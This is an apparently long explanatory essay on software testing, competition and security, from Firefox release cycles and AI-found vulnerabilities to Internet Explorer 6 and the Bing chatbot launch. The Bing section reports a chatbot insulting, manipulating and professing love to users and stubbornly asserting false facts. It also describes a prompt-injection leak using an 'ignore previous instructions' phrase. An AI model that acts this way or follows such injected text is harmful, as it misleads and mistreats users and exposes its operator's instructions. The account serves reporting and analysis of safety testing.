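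Clark and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities in two extended-support versions of Firefox and in the rapid versions that came out alongside them in 2012 and early 2013. Mozilla offers the extended-support versions to organizations, and they get security fixes for about a year but no new features. Each rapid version added 290,000 lines of code on average, while each extended-support update added about 4,700. The rapid versions had 465 vulnerabilities, all but 45 of them in code shared with the extended-support versions, which had 420. If new code were much more dangerous, the gap should have been far larger.

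Mozilla disclosed more vulnerabilities after it switched to rapid release, about 30 every six weeks compared with 22 before. But the six-week totals ranged from none to more than 70, and most of the flaws were in old code. Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to learn new code, and that by then Mozilla has often changed it again. They conclude that rapid release may even have made Firefox safer.

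Extended-support version 10 began as the same code as rapid version 10 and had been through the same test versions. Mozilla had therefore tested both for the same length of time, and they differed in what it did next. The study shows that people who took new features every six weeks faced few additional known vulnerabilities, but it can't show whether another six months of testing would have found more.

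### Hundreds of flaws that testing had missed

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found over two weeks. They included 22 vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then evaluated Firefox with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released that April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this evaluation, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

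Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla uses the model to find bugs. Mozilla tells the model that a particular part of the code has a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model can run the test to check whether it is right. Earlier attempts with weaker models had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Many copies of the model work at once, each on a different file, and Mozilla's staff then sort the results and fix the bugs.

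Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It gives this rating to certain kinds of memory error without checking whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over the browser, because Firefox confines each website to a restricted process called a sandbox.

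Mozilla published twelve of the flaws as examples, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The older one went undetected through the long test periods before 2011 and every rapid release since. Another was in code that both Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Triggering yet another took only a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that 16 bits can hold. Black and colleagues recommend testing this kind of boundary, but fuzzing tools had missed the flaw for years.

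Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). As with Microsoft's security bulletins, the count depends on how hard people look, so the increase does not mean that Firefox became twenty times worse. The count also depends on how bugs are listed. Mozilla grouped 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 under three entries in its public advisories, but it now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of published vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security on their own, because companies do not have to list the ones they find themselves. In October, Firefox 159 came with 167 security patches and Chrome 156 with 52, according to Arghire's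 *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026), but this difference does not mean that Chrome was three times as safe.

Clark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting individual bugs, but they could not count the 20-year-old flaw, which was in Firefox throughout their study. The effect of such undiscovered flaws on their result depends on whether they were in code that both versions shared or in new code that only the rapid versions had. If the shared code contained another 500 vulnerabilities, the totals would be 965 for the rapid versions and 920 for the extended-support ones, a difference of about 5% instead of 11%. If the new code contained another 100 instead, the totals would be 565 and 420, a difference of 35%. The known ages of the flaws from 2026 point toward old code, but this is weak evidence because Mozilla gave exact ages for only two of its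 twelve examples.

Outside researchers had not made up for the gaps in Mozilla's testing. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied about ten years of reports to Mozilla and 14 years of reports to Chromium, the project behind Chrome. Only about 9% of the vulnerabilities in each browser's released versions had been found by more than one person. With so little overlap, many flaws probably remain undiscovered, although prompt patching also prevents some repeat discoveries. Far more outsiders reported flaws in released versions than in test versions, 1,297 compared with 198 for Chromium. A version can therefore spend weeks in testing without many skilled people searching it for vulnerabilities.

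### What cheap testing changes

Fuzzing reached some parts of Mozilla's code much better than others, and few people were skilled enough to find the remaining vulnerabilities by reading the code. This suggests that these gaps limited Mozilla's security testing more than the length of the test period did. An AI model can do much of this reading in parallel, so a company can test more deeply by paying for more computing instead of waiting longer. In May Mozilla said it planned to scan each change as developers added it, and by October it was checking new changes for flaws. If that works, a change released on a two-week cycle could be tested for security as thoroughly as one released on a yearly cycle.

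Better tools would also reduce the harm that a rival does in the earlier worked example, where the rival cut testing from seven weeks to three and left 25 more bugs at launch. If each week of testing removed 50% of the remaining bugs instead of 10%, the firm would test for four weeks without a rival and ship with about 6 bugs. A rival would cut the testing to three weeks and raise the number of bugs at launch to about 12.

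But finding bugs is only part of the work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and many worked long days. Some faults also appear only after a variety of people have used the software for a while. Ruderman noted that security fixes sometimes broke websites or browser extensions in ways that only volunteer testers discovered. A scan also can't determine what a product should allow, which was the problem with ActiveX.

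Mozilla wrote in April that the defects in Firefox "are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the browser (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla may still be right, but one very thorough search had not found every defect.

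Attackers can use AI models too. If Clark and colleagues were right that new code is safer because attackers take time to understand it, a model that reads it in minutes could remove most of that protection. Models also make Ruderman's worry about public fixes more serious. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, can work out how to exploit some flaws from their fixes. Mozilla now keeps the regression tests for such flaws secret until the patch is out, and ships updates every week. It still wants several days to test each update, even though attackers may be studying the fix in that time.

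## Does stronger competition make software less secure?

Stronger competition does not always make software less secure, and a near-monopoly can be worse. After Microsoft beat Netscape, it did little to improve Internet Explorer 6 for years, even though criminals attacked the browser heavily. Microsoft announced a successor only after Firefox had begun to take its users. Researchers who measured how quickly companies release patches found that having rivals sped up patching in one setting and slowed it slightly in another. But patches fix software after release, and a company can patch well and still test very little beforehand.

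### Internet Explorer 6

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, the same year as Windows XP. In May 2003 Brian Countryman, a program manager for the browser, said in an online chat that there would be no more standalone versions. Neowin's *Internet Explorer's days aren't numbered* quotes his reason: "Further improvements to IE will require enhancements to the underlying OS." Anyone who wanted a better Microsoft browser would have to wait for the next version of Windows and buy it.

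The remaining competition looked weak. Most of Mozilla's browser developers worked for Netscape, which by then belonged to AOL, and it was unclear how long AOL would keep paying them. The web developer Simon Willison called Microsoft's plan "incredibly bad news" and expected people to be stuck with Internet Explorer 6 for most of the decade.

In June 2004 attackers were using a flaw in the way the browser kept websites apart. Internet Explorer was supposed to stop a page from one site from controlling a page from another, and it trusted files on the user's own disk far more than anything from the internet. The CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004) explains how an attacker could exploit that trust:

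1. The victim opens the attacker's page, which shows a second page inside a frame.
2. A script opens a dialog box from the frame, and the browser stores a record of which site the frame belongs to.
3. The attacker's server redirects the frame to a file on the victim's disk, such as a Windows help file.
4. The browser relies on its old record, so it still lets the attacker's script control the frame.
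5. The attacker puts a new script in the frame, and the browser runs it as if it came from the victim's disk.

The script could then do anything the user could do. A week after one large attack, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, added a recommendation to use a different browser, according to InternetNews' *US-CERT*. The CERT Coordination Center gave reasons well beyond this flaw, listing weaknesses in Internet Explorer's security zones, help system and ActiveX, among other parts. Microsoft had built these parts so deeply into Windows that a flaw in the browser often gave an attacker significant access to the whole system.

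Competition with Netscape helped create some of these weaknesses, and then for several years no competitor was strong enough to make Microsoft remove them. Internet Explorer's huge market share also made it an attractive target, so the number of attacks is not a fair measure of how insecure it was.

Microsoft did some security work even without a strong browser rival. Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP released in August 2004, stopped web scripts from running with the trust given to local files, which blocked attacks like this one. The update was part of a security effort Microsoft began after the worms of 2001. People with older versions of Windows did not get it.

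### Firefox and Internet Explorer 7

Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. On 15 February 2005, Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 and said it would run on Windows XP. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Microsoft Working on a New Version of Internet Explorer* (2005), Microsoft had long denied that it would update the browser before the next Windows, but changed its plan because Firefox was growing and the next Windows was still more than a year away. eWeek called the change a "complete about-face" meant to stop customers leaving over security and missing features. The first details Microsoft gave were all about security.

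The head of the Internet Explorer team gave a different reason on Microsoft's browser blog. Customers, analysts and business partners had said that Service Pack 2 was an improvement but they wanted "more, sooner". The post does not mention Firefox. Both explanations could be true, because a company has more reason to listen to customers who can switch to a competitor.

In March 2006, Microsoft apologized for neglecting Internet Explorer. Gates told a conference that "we waited too long for a browser release", and Dean Hachamovitch, who demonstrated the new browser, said, "We messed up." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft releases Beta 2 of IE7, as Gates apologizes for long wait* reports both remarks and links the neglect to Netscape's demise. Gates also promised much more frequent releases, perhaps every nine months to a year, according to InformationWeek's *Gates Vows A New Internet Explorer Every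 Year--Or More*. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006, but version 8 didn't come out until March 2009.

Chief executive Steve Ballmer later suggested another cause. In *Ballmer Acknowledges Mistakes, Offers Insights on Roadmap at MIX08* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2008), he regrets the "painfully long gap" of more than five years between the two versions and says that tying the browser to Windows may have held it back. Windows Vista did not go on general sale until January 2007, so a browser that had to wait for it would have been late with or without rivals. But Microsoft had chosen to tie the two together, and it stopped waiting for Vista once Firefox was taking its users.

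Microsoft changed its behavior after Firefox appeared, which is fairly good evidence that the competition mattered. The evidence is weaker because the attacks of 2004 and the government's warning came just before. Both the attacks and Firefox were probably necessary, since people needed a reason to leave Internet Explorer and another browser to switch to.

Firefox did not obviously make Microsoft hurry either. In the blog post, Microsoft promised to release a beta, listen to users, release another and listen again, and said, "We'll ship when the product is ready." It released the finished browser 20 months after the announcement. Because Firefox was already on the market, Microsoft could no longer gain by launching first and needed a browser that people would want to keep using.

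### Do rivals speed up patches?

One case can't show what competition usually does. To study a larger sample, economists have looked at how long companies take to release a patch after learning of a vulnerability, because this is fairly easy to measure.

Different companies' products often contain the same flaw, for instance because they share code. In a 2010 study, Arora and colleagues compared how quickly vendors patched flaws that affected many vendors and flaws that affected only a few. They separated two effects. If the vendors sell similar products, customers can see who is slow to patch and punish that company. If they sell different kinds of product, customers can't make that comparison, but the first patch still reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts pressure on the other vendors to fix it. The researchers found that both effects speed up patching.

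*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that competition for customers brought patches forward by about 52 days on average, and that the threat of another vendor revealing the flaw brought them forward by about 24. Companies with larger sales also released patches sooner, by about 2.5 days for every additional 10% in sales, which the fixed cost of writing a patch could explain. Publicity might also explain some of the differences in timing, since flaws that affect many companies may attract more of it.

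Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied browser patches released between 2009 and 2018 and found that browser makers patched faster when fewer companies held more of the market. This benefit shrank when one company was too dominant.

An earlier version, Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, includes a model that explains why this could happen. Browsers are free, and their makers earn money from each user, mostly through search advertising. Everyone online already has a browser, so better security can win users only from rivals. Each company's security level is then

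√[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who will never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of improving security.

If everyone is willing to switch and a/φ is 1, a monopolist's security level is 0, because it has no competitors to win users from and so spends nothing on security. The level rises to 0.50 with two companies, then falls to 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight. It falls because a company with more competitors gains less market share by improving its security, which justifies a smaller investment. If all companies are equally secure and one improves by 10%, its share rises from 50% to 52.4% when there are two companies, but only from 12.5% to 13.6% when there are eight.

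Jo's monopolist behaves in the opposite way to the one in *Sell First, Fix Later*, which tests for longer than its users would like. The monopolist in that paper has to pay to fix any bugs it leaves in, whereas Jo's loses nothing when its browser is insecure. Microsoft with Internet Explorer 6 was closer to Jo's monopolist, although it kept issuing patches.

To test the model, Jo collected data on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016, about three quarters of them in Internet Explorer. The flaws came from three programs in which researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them to the vendor. Patches took 100 days on average. After controlling for factors such as the flaw's severity, the software's age, the vendor and the date, Jo found that a patch came about five days sooner when one fewer company was competing.

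This effect is small and uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about one to ten days. All the browser makers faced the same number of competitors at any given time, so the 586 flaws represent at most 40 different states of the market, one per quarter. If something else changed over those years that a steady time trend doesn't capture, it could easily produce a five-day difference. The data also leave out flaws that nobody patched.

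The evidence on dominance is weaker. For a company with at least 40% of the market, one of Jo's two statistical methods implies that patches take about 21% longer with each fewer competitor, which reverses the benefit of concentration. In the other method, the difference between dominant companies and the rest could be due to chance. Jo also concludes that dominant companies are generally slower to patch, but the estimates support this only when there are few browsers. With seven browsers, close to the average, the dominant company is an estimated 4% faster by one method and 20 days faster by the other.

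The vendor and the timing of a flaw's publication seem to matter more than the number of competitors. Mozilla patched its flaws about 25 days sooner than Microsoft, other things being equal. Early publication of a flaw was associated with a patch 49 days sooner, but part of that association probably runs the other way, because the reporting programs normally publish a flaw once the vendor has patched it.

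### Do the patching studies disagree?

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers define competition differently. Arora and colleagues measure it by the number of vendors that share a flaw, and Jo by the number of browsers on the market. A browser maker might spend slightly less on security when another browser enters the market, and still rush to patch a flaw that it shares with a rival.

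Their samples differ too. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, much of which customers paid for. Jo studied one kind of free software, in a market that always had between four and eight companies. Jo's figures can't show what happens when a monopolist gets its first serious rival, a change that improves security in the model. The economists might still disagree about a market that goes from five companies to six, but a five-day difference would matter little compared with the months many customers take to install a patch.

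Neither study measures pre-launch testing. A company that patches quickly may have tested thoroughly, or it may have planned to ship early and repair the product later, like the stronger competitor in *Sell First, Fix Later*. Careful testing might even make patches slower on average, if it removes the easy faults and leaves the difficult ones. Patching speed also doesn't show whether a patch works. Microsoft, for example, soon had to replace its quick first patch for the shortcut flaw of 1997.

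### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can show how people behave in different circumstances, which company records seldom do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant acted as a company developing a technology and competed with one other.

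In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

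Two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each in a nine-round game. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the race with a 10% risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. The experimenters had announced in advance that they expected safer play at 90%. In the 10% group, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble did not predict their choices.

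Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it, which would turn a 50% chance into about 67%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that players copy a rival's risks than that they take risks because they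 are behind.

The experimenters found these patterns after seeing the data, so someone would need to repeat the experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the patterns may not be causal, since each choice depended on everything that had already happened in the game.

The game resembles a software launch in that taking risks brings speed, the winner gets most of the reward, and nobody knows exactly when the race will end. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the harm from insecure software falls largely on its users. With less to lose, a company might take more risks than the players did. But a company also has a reputation to protect, and managers deciding on a product worth millions may think more carefully than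 people playing for £2.

The players also knew more about their rivals than companies usually do. After each round, they saw exactly what the rival had chosen and how much risk it had built up. A company can see when its rival launches a product but usually not how well the rival tested it. If managers assume that a rival who launches early must have skipped some testing, they may copy a shortcut that the rival never took. If copying does carry over to companies, a company that shows a competitor it is testing carefully could encourage the competitor to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest greater transparency and monitoring for this reason, although they did not test either.

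### Competing on quality or on a date

Competition seems to improve security when buyers can tell which product is safer and act on it. By 2005, attacks and a government warning had shown people that Internet Explorer was unsafe, and Firefox was free and easy to install. Business customers put similar pressure on Microsoft over its web server after the worms of 2001. Patch dates are also public, so a company that takes months longer than its rival to fix the same flaw risks looking careless.

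Buyers can see when a product launches but not what testing the company gave up to meet that date, as with Netscape's Netcaster. This danger is probably greatest with a new kind of product, when being first seems valuable and buyers have no record of past failures to compare.

Even when companies compete on security, they have the most reason to improve the parts that people notice. One example is Internet Explorer 7's warnings about phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords.

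## What did Microsoft know before it launched the Bing chatbot?

Eleven weeks before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that an earlier version had been abusive. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, reportedly warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot so soon. Microsoft launched it on 7 February 2023, and within days other users were getting similar abuse. The company said that some faults appear only in public use, but most of the faults seen after the launch were already on record or easy to find. It is less clear whether the people who set the launch date knew about the complaints.

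### The announcements of February 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it attracted millions of users within weeks. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was already adding a newer OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Google announced its own assistant, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Google employees complained that the company had rushed its announcement to get ahead of Microsoft's.

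| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft opens a preview of the new Bing, with a waiting list |
| 8–9 February | A student gets the chatbot to reveal its instructions |
| 14–15 February | News outlets report hostile replies and errors in Microsoft's demonstration |
| 16 February | The New York Times publishes Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot |
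| 17 February | Microsoft limits users to 5 turns per chat and 50 per day |
| 21 February | Microsoft raises the limits to 6 and 60 |
| 22 February | Microsoft brings the chatbot to phones |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly hoped that Google would "come out and show that they can dance" (Fortune, 2023). This shows that Microsoft wanted to provoke its rival, not that it feared losing sales by launching later. But Microsoft had good reason to take risks. Few people used Bing, so a strange chatbot could do little harm to its search business, while Google had a dominant product to protect.

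Some of the launch pressure may have come from Microsoft's partner, OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and that Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

### How the chatbot worked

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. On its own, it can't look up today's news, so Microsoft connected OpenAI's model to Bing's search engine, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). For each message, the system sent the model the message itself, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. The model used these to write a reply with links to web pages. Separate programs called classifiers checked messages and replies for harmful content, and could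 block a reply or send the user to ordinary search results.

Microsoft calls a reply "grounded" if the search results or other inputs support it. Giving the model a page with the right answer makes a correct reply more likely, but the model still composes the reply word by word and can produce a plausible number that isn't on the page.

Long conversations caused a different problem. The model replied to each message by continuing the text it was given, including its own earlier replies, and had no fixed character to return to. Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft's instructions are 500 words long and each exchange adds 200 words, ignoring search results. The instructions make up a third of the text after five exchanges and less than 5% after 50. These shares are only a rough guide to the instructions' influence, since a model does not give every word equal weight and Bing passed on only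 the recent part of the conversation.

The content of a conversation probably mattered more than its length. If a user spends an hour asking a chatbot about its secret desires and it plays along, it is likely to keep talking about them. A quarrel can continue in the same way. Microsoft called this problem "conversational drift". Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI there, wrote that long chats could "confuse the underlying chat model". Starting a new chat removes the old text, so limiting the length of each chat should reduce drift.

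### Wrong answers, leaked instructions and hostile replies

Gordon reported that Microsoft's launch demonstration contained several wrong financial figures. When Bing summarized an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, it gave the operating margin as 5.9%, but the report had 4.6%. A Microsoft employee could have found this mistake without a large public trial, by comparing the two before showing the summary to the press.

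Users soon found other errors. Fortune (2023) reported that one user asked when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England, and Bing replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. That date was two months past, but the chatbot kept replying that the year was 2022, and its replies became hostile when the user disagreed. Drift may explain the hostility but not the error, which came in the first answer.

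The instructions leaked even faster. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and print the text at the start of its input. It revealed much of the metaprompt, including the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's words as one piece of text and can't reliably separate the two. Liu's leak was mostly embarrassing, but the same weakness could let an attacker control the chatbot through a web page it reads as a search result.

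The best-known failure was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) quotes Roose as feeling "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" afterwards. His experience was not typical, because he had deliberately pushed the chatbot away from ordinary searches, but he did this only by talking to it.

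Microsoft called Bing a work in progress and described the first week as a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*. On 15 February it said that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or take on an unintended tone. Two days later it introduced the limits on chat length. It also made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

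Microsoft extended the chatbot to phones five days after imposing the limits, and in mid-March it opened the chatbot to everyone, as Fortune (2023) reported. It also confirmed that the preview had been using an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for five weeks. Until then, users had not known for certain which model they were testing.

Problems continued after the fixes. In February 2024 the chatbot, by then called Copilot, told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether the user lived or died, according to Fortune (2024). It also gave the data scientist Colin Fraser mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft said users had deliberately tried to provoke such replies and that it had strengthened its filters.

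### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you," and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another of its replies: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

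Other users joined the thread, and one wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Another exchange, dated 5 December, was about who owned Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran it and accused the user of spreading disinformation (Al-Sibai, *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*). As in the argument over *Avatar*, the chatbot relied on old information and became hostile when corrected.

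Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*), but they probably were. The forum posts predate the launch by more than two months, so nobody could have copied them from the February 2023 news coverage, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

The company was slow to learn from the posts. A customer service representative answered Gupta by asking whether the post was about a Bing issue. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. He also said the team had focused on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI, and that he was surprised by how people provoked the chatbot.

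So Microsoft had the information, but there is no proof that Parakhin or Nadella had seen it before the launch. The trial in India was a kind of beta release, and Microsoft says it began testing the chat feature there in late 2020, more than two years before the launch. Extending the trial would have helped little if nobody passed the complaints to the developers.

### Which model did the testers in India use?

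The forum posts would be a much stronger warning if they concerned the model that Microsoft later launched. In February 2023 Microsoft said only that it had begun the tests in India with "earlier models". Parakhin described gradual changes from a model that Microsoft had built with the chip company Nvidia to OpenAI's best model. The name Sydney therefore doesn't show which model Gupta was using.

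In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release.

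Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam of a 2026 New Yorker investigation.

Gupta was probably talking to an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had been studying GPT-4 since late summer, and Gupta complained in November. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* also found that the replies in the thread used the same sentence patterns and smiling emoji as the chatbot Microsoft launched. But Microsoft could have been testing several models at once, and nobody has published a record of which one answered Gupta.

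Even if Gupta's complaint was about an older model, Microsoft's staff could easily have checked whether the new version had the same problem by typing in Gupta's messages.

### The joint safety board

The joint board was meant to approve models before release. Microsoft (2023), in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review several models, including GPT-4. Shaw gave a slightly different account in 2024, saying that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Both statements could be true if the companies agreed on the procedure before they formally created the board. But then it's uncertain which body should have approved a test in 2022.

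According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. If so, some people responsible for safety knew about the behavior before the launch, whatever Parakhin had heard, and the gate failed even after the board had the information it needed.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and he was campaigning for stronger oversight of AI companies. Microsoft's later confirmation supports his claim about the model, but not necessarily his claim about what the board knew. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it only informally, after a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

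Microsoft might reasonably have thought that a test on a limited number of users was not a release and did not need approval. Its older security rules had a similar gap, since a public beta did not have to pass the main security requirements. But the people in India were already using an unreleased model that could insult them, apparently without knowing what it was, so a review before release would have come too late for them.

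### Microsoft's own tests

Microsoft tested the chatbot in several ways before launch, according to its own account, last updated in April 2023. In late summer 2022, its staff and OpenAI's began attacking a version of GPT-4 that had no added safeguards, to see what harm it could do. Experts from several fields then attacked the Bing version in "numerous rounds", while other testers used it without trying to break it.

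Microsoft also built a system for measuring harm across many conversations:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A program followed the templates and played the part of a user talking to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations as harmful or harmless, using guidelines written for human reviewers.
4. Staff compared its labels with human ones and revised the guidelines until the two mostly agreed.
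5. The labels gave Microsoft a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

This lets a company test far more conversations than people could read, and repeat the test after every change. But it depends on the experts' templates. If nobody writes one in which the user argues about the date, or talks to the chatbot for two hours, the system won't measure what happens. Microsoft's examples of what it measured are harmful content, ungrounded statements and attempts to get around the safeguards, and a declaration of love might not count as any of these.

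The account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how thoroughly Microsoft tested the chatbot. It doesn't give the number of testers, the length of the conversations or the results. It also doesn't specify which parts of the measurement system existed before the launch, what score Bing had to reach, or who could have delayed the release.

Microsoft reports that "early evaluations" found unsupported answers more common for some subjects, including company earnings and exact dates. The chatbot's public errors about Gap and *Avatar* were on these two subjects. If Microsoft ran the evaluations before February, it chose to demonstrate the chatbot on a subject where it knew the chatbot was weak. But it may have run them during the preview.

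### OpenAI's warning

The best evidence that Microsoft knowingly accepted the risk is a warning from OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI advised Microsoft early in 2023 not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training. OpenAI said that reducing inaccurate and bizarre replies would take time, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* notes how accurate the warning turned out to be.

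Further training can change how a model tends to respond, whereas a metaprompt only adds instructions to its input. OpenAI, which knew the model better than anyone, was therefore proposing a delay that might have helped with the hostile replies.

The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship, which had become tense. People at OpenAI had an interest in blaming Microsoft for the chatbot's behavior. No published document shows exactly what the warning said, who received it or why Microsoft went ahead. Launch pressure is a plausible reason, because ChatGPT was already popular and Google was preparing a response, but Microsoft may also have thought the preview would be small enough to be safe.

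### Could Microsoft have found the faults in the lab?

After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who had presented the new Bing, argued more broadly that "you have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi as an example of an approach it criticizes as too risky.

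Mehdi's point holds for rare faults, which a small group of testers will probably miss, as with the Firefox test version that has the fewest users. Real users also have purposes that testers don't think of. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

But the hostile replies were not that rare. Several people had reported them from a limited trial in India, and many more did so in the first week of the preview. Users had also provoked a Microsoft chatbot for fun before. In 2016 they taught Tay, which ran on Twitter, to produce racist messages, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Scott himself said that Microsoft had set out to solve the problems behind Tay so that it wouldn't repeat the mistake.

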